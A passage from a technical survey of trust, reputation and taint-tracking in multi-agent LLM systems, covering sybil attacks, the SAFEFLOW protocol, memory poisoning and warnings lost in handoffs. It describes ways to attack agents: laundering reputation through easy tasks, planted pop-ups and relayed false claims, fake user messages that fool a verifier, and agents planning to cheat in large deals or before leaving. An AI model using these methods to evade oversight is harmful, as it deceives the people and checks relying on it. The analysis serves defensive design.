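Fake identities help an attacker more when scores depend on what agents report about each other, because each one can also vouch for the attacker. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that a large class of such scores can't fully resist this attack.

Each link in their graph carries the trust that one agent reports in another. A reputation function uses the graph to give every agent a score. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on agents' positions in the graph, not on their names. An attacker can create extra identities, link them to each other however it likes, and divide the trust it receives from others among them, but it can't increase the total trust that comes from outside. A function is rank-sybilproof if no attacker can improve its ranking this way.

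No symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. An attacker could build a fake copy of the entire network. A symmetric function ignores names, so it can't distinguish the copy from the original, and the fake version of the most trusted agent scores as highly as the real one. Loiseau gives a stronger version of this theorem in which the attacker needs only one extra identity.

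The theorem doesn't rule out every useful reputation system. It counts even a small improvement in rank as a failure, a requirement that Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) call very strong in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*. It also covers only symmetric functions, which give no participant a special position. It therefore doesn't apply to EigenTrust when the operator names some participants as trusted in advance.

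Hopcroft and Sheldon show how much such a starting point can help. In their system, a walker follows trust links at random and, at each step, has a fixed chance of jumping back to a starting agent. An agent's score is the probability that the walker reaches it before the next jump. An agent's own outgoing links can't raise its score, because they only affect where the walker goes after reaching it. Changing those links also can't move the agent past one with at least twice its score.

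Fake identities help in this system only if the walker sometimes starts at them. In PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, an attacker can raise a page's score several times over by exchanging links with a single fake page. Fake identities don't help at all if the walker always starts from a fixed set of trusted agents, but then an honest newcomer has a score of zero until someone connected to those agents vouches for it.

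Fake identities may benefit an attacker even when they cannot raise its score. The max-flow method scores an agent by the largest amount of trust that can flow to it from the agent doing the rating. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that none of the attacker's fake identities can score higher than the attacker could, but each may score as high. An attacker with a score of 5 could therefore create 100 identities that each score 5, and collect 100 times from a service that gives something to every agent with a score of at least 5.

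Stronger guarantees are possible in other settings. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a system with a proven guarantee of correctness under "extremely pessimistic assumptions".

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the scores in the AppWorld attack, because their formula uses checked results and no reports from other agents, so a fake identity can't vouch for anyone. Xia and Wang nevertheless write that their defences inherit the impossibility. Their attack worked when they split 24 notes jobs among up to six identities, but it had already worked with one. In both problems, an attacker can freely create new identities.

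*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) also scores agents by topic, using the links between them. It gives each agent a list of numbers that represents its reputation across topics, and passes reputation along links according to what each interaction was about. A finance agent that repeatedly calls a respected medical agent gains little, because the calls concern finance. In a test with 50 agents in eight fields, the system returned five agents for each of ten queries, and 78% of the returned agents worked in the right field. Two fake medical agents that boosted each other lowered this to 74%, but attacks from another field didn't lower it.

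The results have only 50 places, so four percentage points is two places. The measure also can't show whether the agents in those places are honest, since a malicious medical agent counts as a correct answer to a medical question. A ring of five finance agents that promoted each other even raised precision to 80%. The attackers' ranks are better evidence. Two malicious agents sent 148 fake interactions, more than twice the number of labelled interactions in the whole network, and still ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50. Seliuchenko found attacks within a single field the hardest to resist, because the fake interactions look like ordinary ones.

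### When the score sets a label

A system that chooses agents by reputation loses work when a score is wrong. If the score also sets a taint label, the error stays with the data. The harm depends on what the score controls. Suppose a newcomer has raised its score to 1.00 with one easy job, and the company uses the thresholds from the invoice example.

| Case | Newcomer scored on its empty record | Newcomer with the laundered score |
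|---|---|---|
| It summarises an invoice from the trusted portal, and the score sets the cap | Refused | Paid |
| It summarises an invoice from the open web, and the score sets the cap | Refused | Refused |
| It endorses an invoice from the open web, and scores above 0.95 allow endorsement | Refused | Paid |

The last row is the most dangerous, because an agent that has read one date correctly could mark the attacker's invoice as trusted, and the invoice would then pass every later check.

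Fixed thresholds also make the evidence gate easier to bypass. An attacker has to beat the best honest agent to win work, but only has to reach a threshold to change a label. With one failed job on its record and β = 0.1, it would need 15 perfect easy jobs to reach 0.6, which counts as partly trusted, and 90 to reach 0.9, which removes the cap.

A simple precaution is to let borrowed evidence make a label stricter but never looser. An agent's poor record at reading dates could then count against it when it wants to check bank details, but a good record couldn't help it. If the Beta score used only direct evidence, a newcomer would need eight correct checks without a mistake to lose the cap and 19 before it could endorse anything. An attacker might still do 19 small jobs honestly and then endorse one large fraud, so the company would also have to limit the amount any one endorsement can release.

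Some designs already connect reputation to labels or access. Tsybulnik, Hamlen and Thuraisingham, in *Centralized Security Labels in Decentralized P2P Networks*, describe Penny, a file-sharing network in which participants rate the integrity and confidentiality of files. A reputation system based on EigenTrust helps assess these labels. Several participants keep the ratings for each file, and the network uses the median of their answers, so a few liars can't change a label. An attacker with enough identities might control most of those participants, though. Penny's labels are only advisory, so a wrong label misleads users but doesn't automatically release anything.

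Chishti and colleagues would go further by giving agents with better reputations more access to data and tools. An attacker with a laundered score could then learn the secret price ceiling. The company could correct the score afterwards and might keep the agent's deposit, but the attacker would still know the ceiling.

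## The SAFEFLOW protocol: agents earn access through a trust score

The SAFEFLOW protocol, which Li, Zou and colleagues published in June 2025, sets exact rules for how much access an agent's trust score gives it and what the agent loses by misbehaving. It assigns a level to every agent and every piece of information, restricts what an agent can do with information at a different level, and moves agents between levels based on their record.

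### Three rules and a deadlock

The protocol has three kinds of participant: the user, the decider (the language model that plans and acts) and the environment, which covers websites, tools and databases. Each has a whole-number level. A low number means both that others can trust the participant and that it may see sensitive information. Information starts with the level of the participant it came from. When it reaches a recipient, the system compares its level with the recipient's.

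| Level of the information | What the recipient may do | Example for an agent at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the recipient's | Read it and act on it | A message from another agent at level 2 |
| Higher (less trusted) | Read it only | A web page at level 3 |
| Lower (more sensitive) | Nothing, because it can't see it | A secret price ceiling at level 1 |

Using one number for both trust and secrecy makes these rules very strict. To protect secrets, a system must stop information from moving to higher numbers, for example from people with clearance to the public web. To protect decisions, it must also stop information from moving to lower numbers, from unreliable sources to more reliable recipients, so information can move only between equal levels.

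Li and colleagues call the result information flow deadlock. In their experiments, the user and the environment start at level 3 and the decider at level 2. The decider can therefore read the user's request but can't act on it. It can't search the web either, because a query written at level 2 can't be sent to a website at level 3. The user can't see the decider's answer for the same reason.

### A model that changes the levels

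A second language model, the verifier, breaks the deadlock by changing levels. Its own level is fixed at a lower number than every other participant's (0 in the experiments). The verifier can endorse information, so that a more trusted recipient may act on it, or declassify it, so that a less trusted recipient may see it.

Before endorsing anything, the verifier checks that the content is harmless, that the user's task requires it, that it contains no sensitive personal data, and that its origin fits the logged history of the task. It also checks that the information's level matches its source. If the information passes, it takes the recipient's level. If it fails, the system stops the task and logs the reason. For declassification, the verifier must also cut the information to the minimum the recipient needs.

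In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a Pixel tablet as cheaply as possible. The shop's page shows a pop-up offering 90% off to anyone who enters their Social Security number, and an unprotected agent types in the user's number. Under the protocol, the screenshot arrives at level 3, so the decider can read the pop-up but can't act on it. The verifier should refuse to endorse the pop-up, because it is malicious and isn't needed for the purchase.

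The written criteria need some repair. Li and colleagues apply all the endorsement conditions to declassification too, but one of them requires the information to be less trusted than its recipient, and declassification arises only when it is more trusted. Read literally, the rules would never allow the verifier to declassify anything. The ban on personal data would also stop an agent from completing a form that requires the user's Social Security number.

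The verifier can change an agent's level as well. A single violation, such as producing harmful content or doing something unrelated to the task, leads to immediate demotion:

new level of the agent = level of the mishandled information + 1

An agent that mishandles level 2 information therefore drops to level 3 and can no longer see level 2 information. Promotion depends on the agent's trust score and lowers its level number, normally by one.

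### Forty-nine clean operations

The trust score is Jøsang and Ismail's Beta score with two changes. It covers only the agent's last 100 operations, and it weights each one by the sensitivity of the information involved:

P = (1 + A) / (2 + A + V)

A is the total weight of the clean operations and V is the total weight of the violations. Li and colleagues specify a uniform prior, which gives the constants. The verifier considers promoting an agent when a task requires information that the agent isn't allowed to see, and P has to exceed a threshold, 0.98 in the paper's example. If every operation has a weight of 1, the threshold works out as follows.

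| Recent record | Calculation | Score | Promotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 clean | 49 / 50 | 0.9800 | No |
| 49 clean | 50 / 51 | 0.9804 | Yes |
| 97 clean, 1 violation | 98 / 100 | 0.9800 | No |
| 98 clean, 1 violation | 99 / 101 | 0.9802 | Yes |
| 98 clean, 2 violations | 99 / 102 | 0.9706 | No |

The invoice company's summariser has 97 successes and one failure, so it needs one more success to be promoted. An agent with two violations in its last 100 operations can't be promoted until one of them is no longer among the last 100.

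The weight of an operation on information at level ℓ is:

w(ℓ) = c · e^(−kℓ)

Low levels mark sensitive information, so both good and bad conduct count for more when the information is sensitive. The paper requires c and k to be positive but doesn't give values, and the choice matters a great deal. Rearranging the score formula shows that an agent passes 0.98 when:

A > 48 + 49V

Suppose k = ln 2, so that the weight halves with each step up in level, and c = 4. An operation then has a weight of 1 at level 2 and 0.5 at level 3. An agent would need 49 clean operations on level 2 information, or 97 on level 3 information. With c = 1, it would need 193 at level 2, but the score covers only 100 operations, so an agent at level 2 could never earn promotion.

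The inequality also shows that one violation cancels out 49 successes of the same weight. Some systems try to get this effect by making penalties larger than rewards. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory store shared by several agents, an agent loses 0.03 points for flagged content and gains 0.01 for a consistent record of writing. But agents start with full trust, and the system blocks them from writing only when their score falls below 0.3. By its formula, a new agent could have 26 flagged items in a row and still write. The SAFEFLOW protocol weights successes and violations equally, but its high threshold and immediate demotion make it much stricter.

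Demotion might not last, though. Suppose an agent has 100 clean operations and then leaks something. Its last 100 operations contain 99 successes and one violation, so with equal weights its score is 100/102, or 0.9804. This is still above the threshold, so the next task that needs the lost access could restore it. The sensitivity weights help if the leaked information was more sensitive than the agent's usual work. With the weights above, an agent with 99 clean operations at level 3 and one violation at level 2 would score 0.962 and stay demoted.

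### What the benchmarks measured

Li and colleagues built their own benchmark, SAFEFLOWBENCH. One part has 332 threat scenarios set on web pages, in apps and in operating systems. Each consists of a screenshot, an instruction from the user, and criteria for success and for unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues tested ten models as the decider, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier. This table shows the results for five of them, in percent. In the remaining cases, the agent did something unrelated to the task.

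| Decider | Unsafe, no protocol | Correct, no protocol | Unsafe, with protocol | Correct, with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| o4-mini | 56.3 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 99.1 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 78.9 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 94.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 68.4 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 92.2 |

None of the ten models did anything unsafe with the protocol on. The rise in correct answers is harder to explain, because a flow rule can stop GLM-4V-Plus from acting on a fake button but doesn't help it find the real one. The verifier and the monitor, which checks each planned step against the user's original task, probably account for much of the rise. At the starting levels, the verifier must approve anything that passes between the decider and the user or the environment before it can be used, so these results depend heavily on the verifier model,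 Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an unprotected agent, the same model acted unsafely in 67.8% of scenarios. Perhaps it is much better at checking one item against a list than at noticing a trap while doing another task. The scenarios may also be easy to judge for a model that is looking for threats.

The other part of the benchmark has 25 scenarios in which two to five agents share a resource. In one, an agent transcribes speech into a document while another corrects the grammar. Across the ten models, agents succeeded in 17 of 250 attempts without the protocol and 221 with it. Li and colleagues credit two features of the protocol that have little to do with trust: locks, which let only one agent change a resource at a time, and a scheduler that puts urgent work first.

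The paper also tests the protocol on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests from users. Harm scores for 14 models ranged from 3.1% to 82.2% without the protocol and fell to 0% with it. An agent that refused every request would also score 0%, and the paper gives no matching figures for harmless requests. The attacker is the user, so the improvement probably came more from the verifier's check for harmful content than from tracking where data came from.

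Each test compares the whole protocol with no protocol, so none isolates the effect of the trust score. The paper also doesn't report how often agents earned promotion or what they did afterwards. The verifier, the monitor and the starting levels could have produced all of these results even if no agent had ever changed level.

### One scale or two

Some information doesn't fit on a single scale. The tax authority's list of registered companies is public but reliable, while a summary that draws on both a web invoice and the secret price ceiling is secret but unreliable. Denning's framework can describe each exactly with a pair of labels, one for secrecy and one for reliability.

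| Information | Pair of labels | With a low number | With a high number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax authority's list | (trusted, public) | Most agents can't see it | Trusted agents can't act on it |
| Summary of invoice and price ceiling | (untrusted, secret) | Trusted agents can act on it | The web can see it |

Li and colleagues chose a single scale because they expected separate labels for integrity, confidentiality and availability to slow agents down and make them stop too often for human help. The argument isn't very convincing for two labels, because FIDES compares them with ordinary code. A single scale creates more mismatches, and the protocol resolves each one by asking a language model, which takes far longer than comparing a second number.

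SAFEFLOW's published rules give information the level of the participant that produced it, regardless of what that participant had read. If the decider reads a poisoned page at level 3 and then writes a message, the message starts at level 2, and other agents at level 2 may act on it. A join would have kept the message at level 3, but the rules contain none. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* still groups the protocol with FIDES, as a design with lattice labels that follow data through every operation. SAFEFLOW's single scale is a lattice, since any linear order is one, but its labels do not carry over from what an agent reads to what it writes.

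The rule against acting on level 3 information doesn't close this gap, because nobody can tell whether a model that has read a page is ignoring it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes attackers who use the same route by planting instructions in the output of low-reputation agents. High-reputation agents then build that output into work that users trust. The user interface can make this worse by giving the reputable agent a gold badge and hiding the other agents' contributions in menus that few people open.

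Promotion widens the gap. An agent that moves from level 2 to level 1 gains access to secrets, and everything it writes from then on starts with a better label. Because the output's level depends only on the agent, a good score can remove taint, which the cap in the invoice example never allowed. Promotion also prevents the agent's former peers at level 2 from reading its messages, and prevents it from acting on theirs, unless the verifier steps in each time.

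### Easy work and sensitive access

An agent can't see information more sensitive than its level allows, so every promotion is based on how it handled less sensitive information than the promotion will let it see. For example, the summariser might earn access to the price ceiling by summarising public invoices, even though there is no evidence of how it handles secrets.

The protocol weights operations by sensitivity so that the easiest work counts for less. But with c = 4, an agent at level 2 could still earn promotion with 97 clean operations on public pages, which software can do in an afternoon. The paper doesn't say whether a web page that the verifier has endorsed counts at its old level or its new one. If it counts at the new level, 49 operations would be enough. The protocol also doesn't score skills separately, so an agent could use trust it earned on unrelated work, as in Xia and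 Wang's attack.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, looked for plans of this kind in a simulated market where GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods of hidden quality. Nobody told the sellers to cheat, and the researchers asked about their intentions before they acted. They detected plans to exploit value imbalance, which usually means behaving honestly in small deals and cheating in large ones, at a rate of 23.2%. Plans to cheat shortly before leaving the market came up every time.

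These figures come from five runs with one old model, and they measure stated plans rather than completed frauds. Asking the sellers about their intentions may also have suggested fraud to them. Still, the result for departing sellers suggests that demotion won't deter an agent that no longer needs access, such as a sleeper agent that has reached its target.

When sellers in the market could back their claims with a deposit, the average number of fraudulent sales per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0. Selling a poor product as a good one earned $6, but a successful challenge by the buyer cost the seller an $8 deposit, leaving a $2 loss. A deposit works less well for secrets, because the owner may never find out about a leak and the information may be worth more than any deposit.

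Tomašev and colleagues recommend limiting the access itself. An agent with a good reputation could have standing permission for routine work, but for high-stakes work it would get access only for the current task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If its score dropped suddenly, the system would cancel its active permissions along the whole chain of delegation. SAFEFLOW could adopt this by letting an agent with a score above 0.98 request the price ceiling for one bid. At present, a promoted agent can access everything at its new level until somebody notices that it has committed a violation.

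*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) describes released open-source software from Microsoft that also promotes agents by score, through four levels of privilege. New agents start at the bottom, where they can only read and run in a sandbox. On a scale of 1,000, a score of 400 unlocks standard tools, 700 allows an agent to coordinate others, and 900 gives full system access. Scores decline without recent good conduct, whereas the SAFEFLOW protocol counts an agent's last 100 operations regardless of age. An agent with 900 points can also modify policies, which include the toolkit's score thresholds, so under the default settings an agent could earn the power to change the rules that limit it. The SAFEFLOW protocol avoids this by letting only the verifier change levels, and no agent can reach the verifier's level.

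Both systems grant privileges based on a total, so good conduct can make up for bad. Zabolotnii (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Score* that success elsewhere should never offset a failed mandatory check. He compared two rules for authorising a coding agent's file changes. One adds up risk signals and refuses a change if the total exceeds a threshold, while the other requires every check to pass. With example weights, the additive rule allowed 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. He proved that, under mild assumptions, it matches the stricter rule only if the threshold is so low that any single risk signal triggers a refusal.

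Zabolotnii's scores rate single actions instead of an agent's history, but the same argument applies to trust scores. In SAFEFLOW, a violation is enough to demote an agent, but 98 successes can outweigh it when the agent seeks promotion. Refusing promotion to any agent with a serious violation among its last 100 operations would fix this inconsistency and stop demoted agents from regaining their old level immediately. It wouldn't help with undetected violations. On 124 new cases, Zabolotnii's stricter rule let through 35 of the 79 changes it should have blocked, because it had no check for the problem.

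### When the verifier is wrong

The verifier decides which information to release, and the trust score depends on how well the system recognises violations. A missed leak therefore exposes the secret and counts as a success for the agent that leaked it. Suppose an agent leaks in 10 of its last 100 operations and the system catches one leak. The system records 99 successes and one violation, so with equal weights the agent qualifies for promotion.

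The verifier is also open to attack, because it reads the text it has to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* calls this a circular dependency, because an injection that deceives the agent may also deceive the model guarding it. Zabolotnii cites a test of a language model that rated the risk of each action from 0 to 10 and sent anything rated 3 or higher to a person. A harmful action averaged 8.1, but only 3.7 after the testers inserted a fake message from the user. In 12 of the 30 runs, the rating was too low for the action to reach a person. The SAFEFLOW results don't show how the verifier would handle text written to deceive it.

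Even accurate trust levels might bias the verifier, which considers the levels of both sender and recipient when it judges content. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested how the displayed identity of an agent affects an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to others. The orchestrator acted on a risky response in 72.0% of cases on average, even when a subagent contradicted it. Hiding the identities was the most consistent defence, while certifying them made the risky agent more believable. The identities were labels such as a model's tier, so trust levels could have a different effect. But a designer could easily hide the levels from the verifier and have ordinary code compare them.

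The protocol's main safeguard against a wrong decision is its log. The system records each operation and the user's original task before the operation starts, then marks the operation complete afterwards. It also records every change of level and the verifier's reasons. An investigator can use the log to trace a fraudulent invoice to the endorsement that let it through, but only after somebody suspects fraud.

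### Reliability along a chain

An agent that has just passed the threshold has an estimated 98% chance of completing its next operation without a violation. If five such agents each perform one operation on an invoice, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five get it right is:

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

A chain of five agents, each with a score of 0.98 and performing one operation, breaks on about one in every ten invoices. Because the score is per operation, the chance of a clean run falls to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, if each agent performs four operations per invoice. To reach a 98% chance of a clean run with one operation per agent, each would need a score of about 0.996. With equal weights, that takes 246 clean operations, far more than the 100 that the score normally covers.

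Failures in a real chain are unlikely to be independent. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the "poisoned pipeline", in which each agent in a fixed sequence trusts the previous agent's output, so one malicious input can reach them all. Tomašev and colleagues add that using similar agents makes failures more correlated.

This doesn't necessarily make the chain break more often on ordinary work. If each of the five agents really fails 2% of the time, at least one fails in 2% to 10% of cases, however their failures are related. Dependence matters far more when agents check each other. Five independent reviewers who each miss 2% of frauds would all miss the same one about three times in a billion, but if they all run the same model, that could rise to 2% of the time. An attacker will also look for wording that deceives that model, and the 98% estimate from ordinary invoices puts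 no limit on how often such wording works.

The protocol limits the damage with a graph that shows which operations depend on which. When one fails, the system signals the affected agents to stop, retry or make a new plan, and it can undo some of their work. Li and colleagues designed this for faults such as a failed data request, but an operator who discovers a bad endorsement could use the same graph to find the summaries and payment requests based on the fraudulent invoice. Recalling a sleeper agent's work requires this kind of tracing, though the protocol can't reverse a transfer that the bank has already made.

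## Ranking sources by trust, and what happens when content is relayed

The SAFEFLOW protocol gives a message the level of the agent that wrote it, regardless of what that agent had read. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), Singh tested what happens under such a rule when an attacker's claim passes through a trusted party. The test used Nous, a memory system for AI agents that limits how much a source can change a belief based on the source's trust tier. A false claim never changed the belief when it came directly from a low-trust web source, but it did every time when a trusted tool relayed it. When the relayed claim kept the tier of its original source, it again failed to change the belief.

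### A memory that discounts weak sources

For each fact, such as a supplier's account number, Nous stores the possible answers and a probability for each. When a new claim arrives, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. How much the claim counts depends on its reliability r, a number between 0 and 1:

r = min(tier of the source, confidence of the wording)

The tier depends on the channel the claim came through. A language model estimates the second number from the phrasing, so "maybe" lowers it and "confirmed" raises it. Attackers control their own wording, so this number alone is useless as protection. False claims that Singh wrote in an authoritative style got an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Taking the minimum of the two prevents confident wording from lifting a claim above its source's tier. The cap in the invoice example works the same way,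 since an agent's score could make a label stricter but never looser.

If there are two possible answers, a claim from a source rated r multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by r / (1 − r). Suppose four sources rated 0.9 have given account A for a supplier. Starting from even odds, A is ahead by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. An attacker then keeps claiming that the account is B.

| Reliability of the attacker's claims | Effect of each claim on the odds of B | Claims needed for B to overtake A |
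|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 0.25 | B never overtakes A |
| 0.5 | × 1 | B never overtakes A |
| 0.6 | × 1.5 | 22 |
| 0.9 | × 9 | 5 |

Below 0.5, each claim counts as evidence against itself, so repeating it only helps A. The limit was similar in Singh's simulation, where Nous resisted any number of claims from sources with tiers up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. In the attacks at a tier of 0.2, four trusted observations established a belief, and the attacker then sent as many as 50 false claims. None of these attacks succeeded against Nous in 400 trials at each number of claims. A memory that kept the latest claim was wrong after a single false one, and a memory that followed the majority resisted three but not ten.

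That limit seems to apply only when there are two possible answers. The published formula spreads the remaining probability, 1 − r, over the other answers, so with n possible answers a claim is neutral at r = 1/n. If Nous had ten possible account numbers on record, the neutral point would be 0.1, and a source rated 0.2 could win by repetition.

Singh assigned the tiers by hand. A reputation score could set them instead, but an attacker who had laundered a score up to 0.6 would then only have to wait.

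### What the discount costs

The rule that blocks false claims from weak sources also blocks true ones. Singh gave an accurate source a tier of 0.3 and had it try to correct outdated or mistaken beliefs. Average accuracy across the regimes tested was 100% without the cap and 54% with it. With the cap, accuracy fell to 21% where the memory received many wrong claims, but only to 88% where conflicts were sparse. When there are two possible answers, every true correction from such a source makes Nous more confident in the wrong one. A supplier that really has changed banks and announces it by email would have this problem.

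In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) found a similar tradeoff in Aegis, a released memory product that Karunanidhi's own company develops. Aegis ranks stored memories by a weighted sum of how well they match the question and how trusted their channel is. Adding three false memories for each of 120 questions, about 1.2% of everything stored, cut accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%. The product's content filter refused none of the 360 false memories, because they were ordinary sentences that contained a wrong fact but no suspicious instruction.

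Ranking by trust hardly helped at the default weights, where accuracy was 31.7%. An untrusted memory can still outrank a trusted one if it matches the question better by more than this margin:

(weight of trust × difference in trust) / weight of match = (0.15 × 0.7) / 0.60 = 0.175

The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for match, which widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy to 47.5%. But the new weights cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2% in a separate test with no attacker, where the evidence needed for the answers had come through untrusted channels. Aegis retrieved no relevant memories for any of the 120 questions in that test.

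Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this kind of formula works, though the experiments covered only two settings, and one in between might do better on some data. Karunanidhi instead proposes limiting how many of the retrieved memories may be untrusted, without ranking all the untrusted ones last, but hasn't built this yet.

### Trusting a speaker and trusting its data

In these tests the trust label always identified the right channel. Singh also tried sending the false claims through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data. Nous gave the claims the tool's high tier, and the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 100%. When Singh gave the relayed claims the tier of their original source, the rate fell back to 0%. The same pattern appeared in a small coding assistant that received a false claim about which database a project used. Singh didn't build a system that tracks origins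 through real tools, so the drop to 0% assumes that such tracking works.

The tool in this experiment worked as intended, passing on what it had received. Reputation describes an agent rather than the data it passes on, which is what taint labels track, so a reliable agent can faithfully relay a bad claim.

In the invoice pipeline, the summariser's score of 0.98 estimates how often its summaries match the documents. Suppose only 20% of the invoices on a website list the right account, and the summariser copies 98% of account numbers correctly. The right account appears in 0.2 × 0.98, or 19.6%, of its summaries. A perfect summariser would raise this only to 20%. It would also copy the attacker's account number correctly every time, whereas a less accurate one might miscopy it and make the transfer fail.

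Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue in general terms, without experiments, that passing a claim through a trusted tool gives no more reason to believe it. A step adds support only if it contributes a new observation or applies a validated rule, such as a calculation. They therefore propose that systems distinguish tools that observe the world, such as sensors and database queries, from tools that generate text, such as a second language model acting as an expert. Generated text would never count as an observation. They also object to systems that treat one model's approval of another model's claim as evidence for it.

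A database query can return a row that an attacker wrote, so a tool's type isn't enough to determine whether its output can be trusted. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* therefore separates a tool's identity from its output. Authentication establishes which tool sent a reply, but the reply still carries the taint of any external data the tool read.

An approval does add new evidence if the reviewing agent compares the account number with the company's supplier register, and the agent's track record is a good reason to believe that it made the comparison properly. If the agent reads only the summary, its approval is evidence only that the text looks plausible, however good its track record is.

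### Louck's origin-bound authority

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) applies this distinction to an agent that stores something in one session and acts on it in another. Its design has a rule against each of three ways that untrusted content can lose the record of where it came from.

| Route | What happens | Louck's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | The agent rewrites untrusted text as a note of its own | The note is no more trusted than its least trusted source |
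| Echo by a trusted tool | A trusted tool returns content that an attacker supplied | The tool's output is no more trusted than its least trusted input |
| Manufactured agreement | An attacker plants several items that support each other | Only independent trusted parties count as confirmation |

A monitor outside the language model enforces these rules. When the agent stores an item, the monitor records its source based on the channel it came through, never on its text. Because the monitor can't observe a tool's internal processing, it gives the tool's output the join of all its inputs' labels. This leads to the usual label creep, in which labels become more restrictive as data is combined.

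Before a consequential action, the monitor checks whether the value that matters, such as the account number in a payment, came from untrusted memory. If it did, two independent trusted parties, such as the company's supplier register and its bank, have to confirm the value. Without that confirmation, the user has to approve the action, and the approval is valid only once, for that payee and amount. Louck's rule is a strict form of endorsement in which the summariser's good record makes no difference.

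Louck described the design in TLA+, a language for modelling a system as a set of states and steps, and ran a program that checks every state a model can reach. The model was small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and two required confirmations. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted item had caused a consequential action without the necessary confirmation or approval. But the checker found violations when the monitor relied on an item's content, relied on a derivation record that the attacker could break, or didn't record an item's origin when the item was stored.

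To go beyond this small model, Louck used the checker to confirm that every step from a state satisfying the safety conditions leads to another such state. Louck argued by hand, rather than with the checker, that this holds for any number of items and sessions.

The guarantee also assumes that the channels are authenticated, so that the first labels are correct, that the confirming parties are independent, and that the attacker doesn't control the user's approvals. The model further assumes that paraphrasing changes an item's text but never its origin label. To achieve this, a real monitor has to connect each note to everything that influenced it, which is the hard part with a language model. Louck acknowledges that a monitor can't always tell which stored value a model used. One of the supporting studies used text matching to find out, but an attacker could evade that by disguising the value.

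Louck's finding that defences based on derivation records are unsound therefore applies only to records that break when an agent paraphrases something, or that mark a tool as trusted regardless of its inputs. A system that reliably joined the labels of all inputs would satisfy Louck's rule.

In tests with eight models and no defence, attacks by the three routes succeeded 68% of the time. None succeeded against Louck's design in 192 attempts by each route. The monitor allowed every legitimate action that trusted parties had confirmed, and it asked the user to approve every unconfirmed action based on untrusted data. The benefit of asking users depends on whether they read what they approve.

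A defence modelled on CaMeL and FIDES did no better than no defence, but *PerMIT* notes that the tested version treated everything retrieved from memory as trusted, so the result doesn't show that FIDES would fail if its stored data were labelled.

Louck also tested what happens when the confirming parties are compromised. Attacks never succeeded with one compromised party, but succeeded 67% of the time with two. When the two relied on the same upstream provider, attacks also succeeded 67% of the time against a monitor that counted confirmations, but 0% of the time against one that treated them as a single party. The second monitor requires information about which parties depend on which others, and a company may not have that information about its suppliers' systems.

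### Warnings that disappear in handoffs

Many pipelines have no such monitor and write the label into the message, where the next model can drop it. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied how often this happens and how it affects models that approve or refuse other agents' actions. The study used 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, that would be acceptable only with verified authorisation. Hu attached a note claiming the action was authorised and varied whether the note marked that claim as unverified. The table shows the percentage of risky actions each model approved, for five of the 11 models tested.

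| Approving model | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked unverified | Same claim, mark removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Losing the mark made a large difference for the first four models. Mistral-7B approved everything even with the mark in place, so a written label gave it no protection.

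The mark often disappeared even without an attacker. Summarising models dropped the unverified status in 10% to 13% of 60 summaries. Models that compressed messages into memory notes dropped it far more often, in 36% to 90% of notes. Hu then connected a summariser, a memory compressor and an approving model in a chain. Across three approving models, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% with the mark intact to 57–81% after the chain.

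With the mark in place, the three models also refused between 47% and 100% of a set of harmless requests. After the chain, they refused none of them. The mark seems to have made the models more cautious about everything without helping them distinguish risky requests from harmless ones.

A better summariser raised the share of notes that kept some wording about verification from 59% to 98%, but two approving models still accepted 43% and 48% of the risky actions. Some of these summaries presented the action as authorised in the main sentence and left the caveat to the end. Adding the tag back to the end of notes that had lost it lowered approval by 15 to 27 percentage points, to between 41% and 69%, though Hu had only 15 such notes for each model.

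Instructing the models to reject unverified authorisation removed the effect in two, worsened it in a third, and led a fourth to refuse many legitimate requests. Most models in the study are small, and stronger ones may preserve warnings better.

Naming the source of a claim did not work as well as warning that it was unverified. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions when the claim was marked "requester-reported", compared with 16% in the same test when it was marked "unverified". "Requester-reported" tells the model who made the claim but not whether anyone checked it.

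### What an explicit source type changes

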